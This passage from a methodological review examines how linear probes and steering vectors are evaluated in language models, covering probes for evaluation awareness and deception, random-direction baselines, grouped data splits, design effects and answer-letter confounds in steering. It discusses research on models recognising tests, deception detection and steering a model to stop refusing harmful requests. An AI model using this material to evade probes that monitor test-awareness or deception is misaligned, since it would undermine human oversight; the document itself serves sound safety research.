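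Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was the same in every pair. He computed a direction from each pair in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The score was the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. The table shows three of the 36 pairs, which all use the same test description, in which human supervisors monitor the model.

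| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from a live application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first wording would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while the third wording would lead to the opposite conclusion. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

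Extreme correlations are common with only four models, so the range is less striking than it looks. If the scores were normally distributed and had nothing to do with size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely. The range mainly shows that any effect of size on these models is small compared with the effect of wording. But the pattern for each wording isn't just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël divided the test prompts into random halves, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, which implies a reliability of about 0.87 for the full set.

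The directions also depend on the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Only 0.8% of the variance in scores came from consistent differences between models. Noël estimates that a comparison between models using one wording has a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. He suggests a minimum of about nine wordings, on the generous assumption that models differ as much as published scores imply.

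Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that scores rose with model size across 15 models, while Manek (2026) found that they fell across 11. Noël points out that both correlations are within his range. This only weakly supports wording as the cause of the disagreement, because his range covers nearly every possible correlation and the two studies also used different models.

The main experiment also covered only four models from one family, and Noël wrote the wordings to differ, so they are not a sample of what researchers would normally write. He later repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations again ranged from negative to positive (−0.622 to +0.999 for Qwen3 and −0.843 to +0.995 for OLMo-2), but most were positive (67% and 83%). Consistent differences between the OLMo-2 models accounted for 13.1% of the variance, compared with 0.8% in the main experiment.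 Wording clearly matters in all three families, but the exact shares may not hold for other models.

### Wording in deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in deception probes. Their probes predict whether a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) told the model to be honest or deceptive. The same factual statement is inserted as the model's answer in both cases. They fitted 2,000 probes with different system prompts, layers, sets of facts and choices of tokens, and calculated how much each contributed to the variance in AUROC.

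| Source of variance | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. On Gemma they tried only three layers, all between 20 and 31, but they wrote 57 pairs of system prompts for the project, so wording had more opportunity to affect the results. Layer might have a larger share if they also tested very early layers.

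Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive, and that different prompts pick out different kinds of intention. Noël's results suggest instead that each wording yields a somewhat arbitrary direction, and that these directions happen to score differently on the test data. In one check, Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, and in 45% of cases the same probe was also best on the other half, compared with 6% by chance. This check can't distinguish between the two explanations. Random directions would also tend to keep their ranking, because each would have a fairly stable AUROC on data of the same kind.

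In a second, more informative check, the researchers generated a dataset for each of the 16 types of deception and scored every probe on every dataset. The probe written for a dataset's type of deception ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with 3 expected by chance. The wording therefore seems to have had some of the intended effect, but not reliably.

### Published scores and shuffled labels

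Noël also asked what a direction with no information about testing would score on the same data. The 400 prompts in the scoring set were either synthetic multiple-choice questions, labelled "test", or real user requests, labelled "ordinary use". A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could do well by responding to words such as "choice".

For the meaningless directions, he used the prompts that Manek had released, 204 questions that each appear with two different answer letters. Manek's direction is the average difference in activations between the two versions. Noël gave each difference a random sign before averaging:

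shuffled direction = average of ±(difference for each question)

Shuffling the labels makes them meaningless but keeps the prompts and the method the same. Noël then chose the best layer for each shuffled direction the same way as for the real one. Manek's code contained two ways of formatting the prompts and no record of which one produced the published numbers, so Noël used both on each of four models.

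The shuffled directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, and the shuffled directions averaged 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was lower than the shuffled average with either format (0.220 and 0.203). None of the four models scored two standard deviations above its shuffled directions in both formats.

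Noël also reanalysed the main claims of the two earlier studies, with different results:

- Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation between score and model size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561 after he subtracted the estimated gain from choosing the best layer. That gain was about 30% of a typical score but hardly grew with model size.
- Manek had reported that the best layer moves to a different depth in larger models. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%, so the data can't show whether there is a shift.

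The first claim has been tested with only one correction, and it held up. Noël could not compare it with shuffled directions, because he would have needed the original prompts and new runs on 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The second claim may be right that the best layer shifts with model size, but the curve is too flat near its peak to identify that layer. These experiments examine only one way of measuring whether models can recognise a test, so they don't settle whether models can do it.

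### Why a random direction can separate two sets of prompts

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction should be nearly perpendicular to any particular direction of interest, so it seems that it should score close to 0.5. To see why it may not, let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, V the total variance within a class, added up over all D dimensions, and u a random direction. On average, u picks up |δ|²/D of the squared difference and V/D of the variance. D cancels, so if g is the gap between the classes along u, in standard deviations,

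g² ≈ |δ|²/V and AUROC ≈ Φ(g/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x.

Suppose there are 4,000 dimensions and the classes differ by two standard deviations along one of them. If the variance is equal in all dimensions, g² is 4/4,000 and a typical random direction has an AUROC of 0.51. If almost all the variance is split equally among five dimensions, g² is 4/5 and the typical AUROC is 0.74, or 0.26 if u points the other way. Real activations are usually closer to the second case, with most of their variance in a few directions, and large differences in layout or topic tend to lie along those directions.

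Noël gives this derivation and tests it on his own data. It predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, after reversing any score below 0.5, and he observed 0.599. But it doesn't predict which models have higher scores, so he treats it as a rough account.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how far from 0.5 random directions can score on a small dataset. Some fact-checking systems first ask a language model to split a passage into separate claims. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B biographies in which one year was wrong and told it to correct any errors. It restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the wrong one in 62. Yen then tested whether a probe could tell these two kinds of claim apart. The probe had been fitted on a different dataset, in which a passage either agrees or conflicts with what the model remembers.

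At layer 28, the last one, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, above the range of 0.09 to 0.91 that contained 95% of random directions. At layer 19 it had 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.95, which would normally count as strong evidence. But the upper limit for random directions at that layer was 0.92, so a random direction could plausibly have scored as well as the probe.

The AUROC at a given layer also barely changed when Yen had the model write all the claims again. As with the split-half test of the deception probes, this stability is not evidence that the probe detects anything relevant, because any fixed direction has a stable score on data of the same kind. A permutation test that accounted for the choice of layer gave p = 0.0005, but the scores of many random directions are also related to the labels on these data.

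Yen tested 21 layers and used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of 21 p-values to be below 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. Only layer 28 passed, both when Yen drew random directions uniformly and when he drew them to match the variance of the activations used to fit the probe. When he matched the variance of the claims themselves, no layer passed, and the corrected p-value for layer 28 was 0.15.

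A high score also doesn't identify a unique direction. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), two directions for detecting harmful requests had nearly the same AUROC, although the angle between them averaged 73 degrees. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) finds that ordinary cosine similarity predicts AUROC poorly, while a version weighted by the variance of the activations tracks it closely, as expected from the formula above.

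### Choosing a null direction

Random directions used as a baseline should go through the same layer selection as the probe, just as shuffled data should in a permutation test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe and a mean of 0.48 for ten random directions, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 0.81 is the probe's best result at any layer on the 120 test prompts, while the random directions' score involved no such selection. The probe would probably still score higher in a fair comparison, since it is more than three standard deviations ahead, but by a smaller margin.

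*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe that detects text that breaks a written rule with random directions given the same choice of layers. The random directions scored between 0.53 and 0.71 on seven public benchmarks. No single number can therefore replace 0.5 as the baseline, and a team has to measure the baseline on its own data.

The average of the null scores can be misleading, because random directions are as likely to score 0.2 as 0.8, so their average will be close to 0.5 even on Yen's data. A team should compare its probe with the upper end of the null distribution, which isn't always high. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that random directions all scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, on test prompts from one benchmark and one collection of chats.

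How to draw the directions is harder to decide. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three methods:

- Uniform random directions ignore the activations altogether, so they are usually the easiest to beat.
- Directions drawn from the few dimensions in which activations vary most are a harder test, because they can pick up large differences in layout or topic.
- Averages of pair differences with random signs, as in Noël's test, also keep the prompts and the method of the real probe.

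The third method has a flaw. *SteerCheck* warns that a direction with random signs may still resemble the real one. Let c be the cosine similarity between one pair's difference and the average over all pairs. Random signs don't cancel the part that the pairs share exactly, and what is left of it shrinks no faster than the noise as the number of pairs grows. The cosine similarity between the shuffled direction and the real one is therefore about

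z·c/√(z²c² + 1 − c²)

where z is a standard normal draw. In Manek's prompts c is 0.138, so the shuffled directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 with the real one, in either direction. That is probably too little to explain why they reached 70–116% of the published scores. In Noël's own 36 wordings, where every pair shares the same task text, c is 0.9925. If he shuffled those labels in the same way, about four in five shuffled directions would have a similarity beyond 0.9 or −0.9. They would score almost the same as the real direction, because his measure ignores the sign. His finding that his own directions fell below this null in three of seven models would then be weak evidence against them.

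A team can check for this by reporting how similar its null directions are to the real one. It also needs enough null directions. For one comparison, Yen used 100 probes fitted to shuffled labels, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. Correcting for 21 layers raises that to 0.21, so no probe could have passed the significance test.

A probe that beats every null direction may still depend on wording. On one benchmark that Sadhu and colleagues tested, their probe scored 0.784 and random directions scored 0.576, but a classifier that only counted words and had no access to the rule scored 0.982.

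## Re-splitting the data by pair, template or scenario

A probe can score well by recognising test prompts that are near-copies of prompts in the fitting data. Controls that use random directions or shuffled labels can miss this flaw. Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt gives the copies unrelated labels, so recognising them no longer helps and the shuffled probes score about 0.5. The real probe will score much higher than the shuffled ones even if its whole advantage comes from the copies. Researchers can check for this by re-splitting the same data so that related prompts stay on the same side, then comparing the scores from the two splits.

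### How near-copies change a score

Suppose every prompt has exactly one near-copy, and a random split puts a share f of all prompts in the fitting data. Take a probe that knows nothing about the property. It gives each test prompt the label of its near-copy, and guesses if the copy isn't in the fitting data. If a share q of the near-copies have the same label as their partners, the probe's accuracy will be about

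f·q + (1 − f)/2 = ½ + f(q − ½)

Suppose a probe gives each test prompt the label of its near-copy if that near-copy is in the fitting data, and otherwise guesses at random. With 80% of the prompts in the fitting data, its accuracy is 90% if near-copies always share a label, 50% if they share it half the time, and 10% if they always have opposite labels. Contrastive pairs have opposite labels by design, so splitting a pair between the fitting and test data can push a probe's accuracy below chance.

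A linear probe can come close to this behaviour because activations often have more dimensions than a study has examples, which lets the probe fit each example almost individually. The two activations in a contrastive pair can be written as c + d and c − d, where c is their shared content and d is the part that depends on the label. The probe's scores for them are S + D and S − D, with S = w·c + b and D = w·d. If the first is a positive example in the fitting data, fitting makes S + D positive. If the second is in the test data, the probe classifies it correctly only when S − D is negative, which requires D to be larger than S. A probe that has mostly learned the content of the prompt has a large S and a small D, so it misclassifies the second example.

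Yen trained a probe to detect conflicts between a passage and the model's stored knowledge. The data contained two versions of each example, one with a conflict and one without. When Yen split the rows at random, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far worse than guessing. When he kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split, it was 56%. Without the second result, a researcher might have thought the probe had found the right direction with the wrong sign. Reversing its answers would have raised accuracy to 75.6% on the random split but lowered it to 44% on new pairs.

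In the invented study of deceptive answers, each scenario family has five deceptive and five honest prompts, so recognising the story does not by itself help the probe predict the label. The random split still makes the test easier, because the probe can learn what separates deceptive from honest prompts within one story, such as a repair bill that comes up only in the deceptive prompts about the gearbox. The leak would be much worse if all the prompts in a family had the same label. Nearly every test prompt would have another prompt from its family in the fitting data, so a probe that only recognised stories would score close to 100%.

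### Making a grouped split

The team needs to decide which prompts belong together before it fits anything. One way to do this is:

1. List everything two examples could share apart from the label, such as a contrastive pair, a template, a story, a source question or a translation.
2. Put examples that share any of these in the same group. If prompt A shares a story with B, and B shares a template with C, all three stay together.
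3. Look for copies that the records don't mention: identical texts, texts with long runs of words in common, and identical or nearly identical activation vectors. Merge the groups that contain them.
4. Assign whole groups to folds at random, while keeping the folds similar in size and in their mix of labels.
5. Use the same groups for every later division, including the inner folds that choose the layer.

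Step 2 can merge the whole dataset into one group, and the team must then choose what to hold out. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* combines 340 sentence contexts with words for demographic groups, such as "Christian colleague" and "Muslim colleague". It groups its folds by context and keeps the two sentences in each pair together, but the same demographic words appear in both the fitting and test data. Its AUROC of 1.000 therefore shows that the probe works in new contexts, though the probe may do this just by detecting the words. To hold out both contexts and words, the researchers would have to discard every sentence in which only the context or only the word is held out.

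### The same data under two splits

Three other comparisons found much smaller differences than Yen did. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then fitted probes to distinguish the two copies' activations. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong result planted in an earlier step, and fitted probes to detect it. The bias paper compared splits on a harder version of its data, in which only 30% of the sentences mention a demographic group and the rest have random labels.

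| Probe | Kept on one side | Change in score after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Yen, layer 8 | Both versions of an example | Accuracy up by 0.316 |
| Zolfaghari, five models | Answers to the same question | AUROC down by less than 0.007 in most models, 0.019 at most |
| Goel and colleagues, five models | All versions of an arithmetic problem | AUROC between 0.003 lower and 0.003 higher |
| *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, two models | Sentences with the same context | AUROC down by 0.011 at most |

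In all four rows the groups contain both labels, so recognising a group reveals little about the label. The bias paper explains its own small difference this way, and warns that groups in ordinary text collections aren't guaranteed to contain both labels. None of the rows includes groups with a single label, where the formula above predicts the most inflation. The small changes therefore don't justify using random splits on data where, for example, each template produces only deceptive or only honest prompts.

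Yen's result differs from the others because the label was barely readable at layer 8, so the content of the example dominated the probe's score. At the best layer, accuracy with pairs kept together was about 88%. Goel and colleagues' probes, by contrast, scored above 0.99 with either split, which left almost no room for inflation. Whatever they detected was evidently similar from one problem to the next.

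Goel and colleagues conclude that their probes have not memorised base problems or templates. The comparison supports the claim about problems better than the claim about templates. The 500 problems in their dataset came from only 12 templates, an average of about 42 problems each, so the fitting data would normally include problems with the same wording as a held-out problem but different numbers. To rule out memorised templates, the researchers would need to hold out whole templates.

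They also held out each of their five types of error in turn, such as results that were ten times too large, and AUROC always stayed above 0.91. This is better evidence that the probes detect something general. However, they report pooling the clean examples across these splits. If the same clean examples were used for both fitting and testing, the AUROC values are too high, because the probe had already learned to give those examples low scores.

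### Confounds that every group shares

A grouped split doesn't remove a cue that appears in every group. In the invented study, every family contains file names that begin with "dec" and "hon". If the model's input includes those names, a probe that detects them can score 100% however the team divides the families.

Goel and colleagues' results could depend on such a cue. Their AUROC at the last token of the prompt is 0.5 before the first layer and rises by 0.38 to 0.41 after it, which seems too early for a model to have checked a calculation. They acknowledge that digits, units, magnitude and length are related to the label. A text-only baseline with the same groups would show how well these features predict the label by themselves.

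In a clearer example, Yen fitted some probes directly to claims from the biographies and kept all the claims about one person in the same fold. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 or higher on four comparisons. In one of them, all the claims were faithful to their source, and the probes distinguished them by which version of the biographies, with its accompanying instruction, they came from. The probes scored 1.00 at every layer. Both versions occurred across many people, so holding out people couldn't stop the probes from using the difference between them.

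Duplicate activations at first misled Zolfaghari in a control experiment. She fine-tuned two models on random sets of examples that had nothing to do with honesty, and fitted a probe to tell their activations apart. She expected the control to be uninformative, but its AUROC was close to 1. Some activation vectors were exactly or nearly identical, because she had averaged the activations over each text's tokens, and short or templated texts can produce the same average. When identical vectors fell in different folds, the probe could match a test vector to one it was trained on.

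Zolfaghari then grouped the duplicates and reran the control, and the AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00. She doesn't report how much the score fell, so it's unclear how much the duplicates had contributed. They were a leak, but they can't explain most of the result. The two models have different weights, and fine-tuning had evidently changed each model's activations in a way that a probe could detect in any text. The probe could therefore tell which model had produced the activations, even though the control contained no information about honesty.

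The main experiment has the same problem, because one model supplies all the "honest" activations and another supplies all the "dishonest" ones. Zolfaghari argues that the trace of fine-tuning is largely separate from honesty, since the directions found by the two probes had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because fine-tuning could leave a trace in a different direction in each pair of models, so the main probe could still be detecting a trace unlike the control pair's.

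Results on reworded questions can also be hard to interpret. The main probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on questions from MMLU, a different benchmark, but a direction fitted on the original questions scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of such questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on wording, but wording alone is an odd explanation, because MMLU's questions differ more from the originals in wording than any paraphrase does. She also notes that the models in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings. If she applied a direction from the original models to retrained ones, a probe that had learned to recognise the original models would also score poorly.

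### New items, templates, scenario types and datasets

How far a score generalises depends on what the team holds out. Each row of the table describes a harder test than the one before, though a new dataset can still be easy.

| Held out | Example from the invented study | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Another prompt about the car dealer | The probe works on more prompts from the same stories |
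| Templates | A sales conversation with a new structure and wording | It doesn't depend on the wording of one template |
| Scenario types | Medical advice, when the fitting data has only sales | It works in kinds of situation it hasn't seen |
| Datasets | Deceptive answers that another team collected | It works with other writers, sources and labelling rules |

A test on new items can be weaker than it looks if those items closely resemble the training data. In 2021, Patrick Lewis, Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel examined three standard question-answering datasets and found that about 30% of the test questions had a close paraphrase in the training data, and 60–70% had an answer that appeared somewhere in it. A simple method that returned the answer to the most similar training question did better than a language model fine-tuned to answer from memory. The models they tested did far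 worse on questions without such overlap.

Single words can leak in the same way. In 2015, Omer Levy and colleagues studied classifiers that take two words and decide, for example, whether the second is a category that includes the first, as with "cat" and "animal". They found that the classifiers had learned which words are typical categories instead of the relation between the two words. With a random split, "dog, animal" can be in the training data and "cat, animal" in the test data, so a classifier can answer "yes" whenever it sees "animal". Putting each word in only the training data or only the test data prevents this, but a classifier could still learn what category words have in common and answer "yes" to "piano, animal".

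In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested probes on scenario types left out of training. They studied how models assign responsibility and blame, and fitted probes for five factors, including whether a person acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. In one story, a general orders a strike on a building without knowing that workers are inside, but the platoon leader and soldier who carry it out do know. The stories come from 11 templates in eight scenario types, and each fold held out one type. Three templates that shared a company setting but differed in the characters' relationships would therefore all be in the same fold. The researchers also fitted separate probes for Chinese and English, so that no probe could train on the translation of a test story.

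Yu and colleagues used ten random folds for their other stories, which they adapted from Reddit posts. Their best results were close to 90%, for intention and duty, where chance is 50%. Because the main charts combine the predictions from both kinds of story, these results don't show how well the probes did on unseen scenario types alone.

Even the stricter folds leave some roles in both the fitting and test data. Yu and colleagues fixed certain factors according to a character's role, and chains of command occur in more than one scenario type. If subordinates usually act under pressure in the fitting data, a probe could predict pressure in a new setting just by detecting that the character is a subordinate. Their text-only baseline may not reveal this, because its input includes the story but not the question, which identifies the character being asked about. Holding out relationships as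 well as settings would be a better test.

A new dataset changes many things at once, so a good score is more impressive, but a bad score is harder to explain. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests did worse on OR-Bench than on XSTest, but the drop could come from the topics, the writing style or a different definition of harmful. Two datasets can also share a confound, for example if alarming words appear mostly in the harmful requests of both.

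### How many independent prompts a dataset contains

Grouping removes the advantage of having seen a prompt's siblings, but 400 related prompts still carry less information than 400 unrelated ones. Let σ² be the variance of the result on one prompt (right or wrong), m the number of prompts in each family, and r the correlation between the results on two prompts in the same family. The variance of a family's total is

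mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

It would be mσ² if the prompts were independent. The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the families increase the variance of the overall score. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

For 400 prompts in families of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the prompts give as much information as about 73 independent ones. If the probe's accuracy is 90%, its standard error is 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.5. A single test fold of 80 prompts gives only as much information as about 15 independent prompts, and the standard error is nearly 8 points.

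Writing more prompts for the same stories hardly helps. With 100 prompts in each of the 40 families, the team would have 4,000 prompts, equivalent to about 79 independent ones. Adding 40 new families of 10 instead would take only 400 more prompts and raise the equivalent to about 145. Yu and colleagues are similarly limited in what they can conclude about scenario types in general, since they have only eight, however many questions each contains.

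The formula applies to averages, such as accuracy, when families are equal in size. For AUROC, a team can draw whole families at random with replacement, recompute the score each time, and take the confidence interval from the resulting scores. Yen resampled people this way and got an interval of 0.866 to 0.939 for one AUROC, compared with 0.863 to 0.940 when he treated the claims as independent. The intervals are nearly identical because the 67 claims in the smaller class came from 63 people, so almost every claim came from a different person.

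Repeated examples have a larger effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* replaced the activations with random noise and measured how often its test for a real signal gave a false alarm. The paper had adjusted the test to keep false alarms below 5%, and in most conditions the rate was between 1.7% and 4.1%. The rate rose to 12% when the paper drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so that some appeared more than once. The folds were grouped and the average AUROC stayed close to 0.5, but the scores varied more than the test assumed.

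Significance tests need the same correction. Yu and colleagues tested whether steering along a probe's direction shifted more than half of a model's judgements the expected way, and required a p-value below 0.01. They acknowledge that the test ignores dependence between questions about the same story. If 55% of 700 independent judgements shifted as expected, the p-value would be about 0.005. With three questions per story and a correlation of 0.5 between shifts within a story, the design effect would be 2 and the p-value would be about 0.03, which is above the threshold.

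## Steering experiments: choice of layer and strength, answer letters and random directions

A steering experiment involves more choices than a probe, because the team must also decide how hard to push the model and how to score what it writes. In the invented study of deceptive answers, the team makes six choices when it steers the model towards honesty, and each can inflate the result:

1. It writes the contrastive pairs. If the honest answers are all shorter, the vector will encode length as well as honesty.
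2. It picks one of 32 layers.
3. It picks one of seven strengths.
4. It picks a measure of behaviour, such as the probability of the honest option in a two-option question, or the share of honest answers in free text. These can disagree, and it is tempting to report the one that moved more.
5. It sets a limit on how much the model's writing may deteriorate. A looser limit allows stronger vectors with larger effects.
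6. It picks a judge, usually another language model with scoring instructions. A judge may count garbled text as honest because it contains no lie.

### Choosing the layer and strength

Picking the best of the 224 combinations on the test prompts inflates a steering result for the same reason that it inflates a probe's score, but the amount of luck now depends on the strength. Suppose a vector has no real effect on honesty but changes the verdict on a share f of the prompts, half of them in each direction. Over n prompts, the standard error of the change in honest answers is

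√(f/n)

If the verdicts a steering vector changes are equally likely to become right or wrong, the score still varies by chance. On 80 prompts, the standard deviation of the change in score is 1.6 percentage points for a weak vector that changes 2% of the verdicts, and 5 points for a strong one that changes 20%. Strong vectors are therefore more likely to get the best score by chance, so a team that searches on its test prompts will tend to choose too large a strength.

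Several recent papers choose the layer and strength on items outside the test set. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2026) compares five steering methods and measures their side effects on 18 datasets. It builds the vectors on 40% of each steered dataset, chooses settings on 10% and reports results on the other 50%. For a model with 32 layers, the search covers about nine layers and seven strengths. One validation set has only 20 items, so the standard error of a score on it can reach 11 points, although two other sets contribute to the same choice. This noise may lead to a poor setting, but it doesn't inflate the reported effect.

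In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues fixed the layers in advance. They chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and reported results on the other half. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained a model to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test. They chose their steering settings on a question-answering dataset that isn't among their 16 benchmarks, and on held-out messages from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

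*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) studies whether steering for one behaviour weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to predict the best layer before steering.

| Work | Choice of layer | Choice of strength | Separate items for results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Search on validation data | Same search | Yes |
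| AxBench | Fixed in advance | Search on half of the instructions | Yes |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Search on other datasets and held-out chats | Same search | Yes |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Best block of five layers on training transcripts | None, as it reports all seven | Yes |
| Li and Kasneci | Main text does not say | Fixed values, with results for each | Yes for behaviour scores; not stated for the layer |
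| Billa | Tests every layer and predicts the best | Adds the vector at its original length | Description of the experiment does not say |

Billa builds each vector from prompts with a target answer and prompts with other answers, then applies it to the second kind. The description doesn't include a separate test set, but that isn't evidence that the same prompts were used for building and testing. Some of the effects are also too large for such reuse to explain. For example, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in one model.

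Billa's results also show the risk of choosing the layer by convention. Many researchers steer at the middle layer, but for five kinds of factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, steering had no effect there and worked only at late layers. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, which is another reason to be cautious about the small steering experiment in the reasoning-mode study.

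### Quality limits and judges

Siu and colleagues discard any setting that changes the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and allow at most 0.1. This limit can decide whether a method seems to work. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing harmful requests, the best validation scores for two methods were 0.012 and 0.066 with the limit, and 0.578 and 0.524 without it. On Gemma-2-2B, another method scored 0.723 without the limit, but none of its settings met it. Side effects often more than doubled without the limit. A team should choose its limit before it sees any results, or report the effect at several limits.

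Siu and colleagues checked two of their judges against human ratings of 100 answers each and found 93% and 96% agreement. For social behaviours such as flattery, they relied on an earlier check that had found weaker agreement, and they advise readers to treat those results as trends. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* did not compare its judge with human ratings, and each judged score is an average over only 24 answers.

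### Vectors that encode the answer letter

Researchers often build steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and options, but one ends in "A" and the other in "B". The researchers record the activations at that final letter, so the difference between the two includes whatever distinguishes A from B. Suppose A is the answer that shows the behaviour in a share p of the pairs. Then the vector is roughly

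v = b + (2p − 1)·a

where b is the part due to the behaviour and a is the average difference in activations between the two letters. If the behaviour always goes with A, the vector contains all of a. If it goes with A exactly half the time, the letters cancel. Assigning the letters by coin flip leaves a remainder of about a/√N for N pairs, or 14% of a with 50 pairs, so it's better to balance them exactly.

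The same problem can arise in the test. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the behaviour by β and the log-odds of answering A by γ. The measured shift is β + γ on items where A shows the behaviour and β − γ on the others. If A shows the behaviour on 80% of the items, the average shift is β + 0.6γ, and a vector that only promotes the letter A will seem to promote the behaviour. If A shows the behaviour on half the items, the average shift is β. Half the difference between the shifts on the two sets of items is γ, so a team can report both β and γ.

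Billa's analysis suggests how a vector could promote a letter directly. The last step of a language model turns activations into a score for every next token, and this step is approximately linear. Adding a vector therefore adds roughly the scores that the vector would produce by itself. In three models, the target word's score from the vector alone correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. These experiments aimed to promote a single word, so raising its score was the intended effect. In a multiple-choice test, the same mechanism could raise the probability of "A" without making the model more honest.

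Balancing the answer letters doesn't balance the words "yes" and "no". If "yes" shows the behaviour in most of the pairs, the vector may encode agreement. One measure in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* has a similar weakness. The paper steers the model while it reads a transcript, asks whether the assistant was, for example, deceptive, and compares the probabilities of YES and NO. A vector that made the model say yes to any question would score well. Also asking whether the assistant was honest would expose such a vector.

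Other papers vary the order of the options. Siu and colleagues randomise it when they build vectors from multiple-choice pairs. Donnelly and colleagues ask a second model whether some activations indicate "evaluation" or "deployment", and one of their scores averages over both orders of the two words.

### Examples that move the wrong way

Daniel Tan, David Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering works unevenly. They built vectors from multiple-choice pairs for about 40 behaviours and tested them on two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families. For each test example, they added the vector at a range of strengths and measured the slope of the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. For several behaviours, the slope was negative in close to half of the examples, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour. Some of the variation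 between examples depended on whether the answer showing the behaviour was A or B, or yes or no, so the vectors had partly captured the answer format.

A mean effect can hide this. If the effects on individual examples are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share that moves the wrong way is

Φ(−μ/σ)

If a steering vector's effects across examples are normally distributed with a mean of half a standard deviation, 31% of them are below zero. On 500 examples, the same mean is 11 standard errors above zero, so a significance test would clearly show that the vector works on average. A larger test set would make the mean more precise but leave the 31% unchanged. The team should report this share as well as the mean. If it scores free text, it also needs several answers per prompt, because a change in a single sampled answer may be chance.

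Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable, using the same Llama model and 36 datasets of two-option questions. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and where the activations for the two answers were further apart along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and badly matched pairs could make the directions less similar and also weaken the steering effect. Either way, measuring how similar the directions are is useful because a team can do it before generating any text.

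Li and Kasneci cite Tan and colleagues to explain why they restrict their main tests to the three most steerable behaviours: power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to be corrected. This suits a study of side effects, since nobody would use a vector that fails to steer the model. But the steering effects in their main tests are probably larger than a team should expect for a new behaviour.

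### Random directions and other controls

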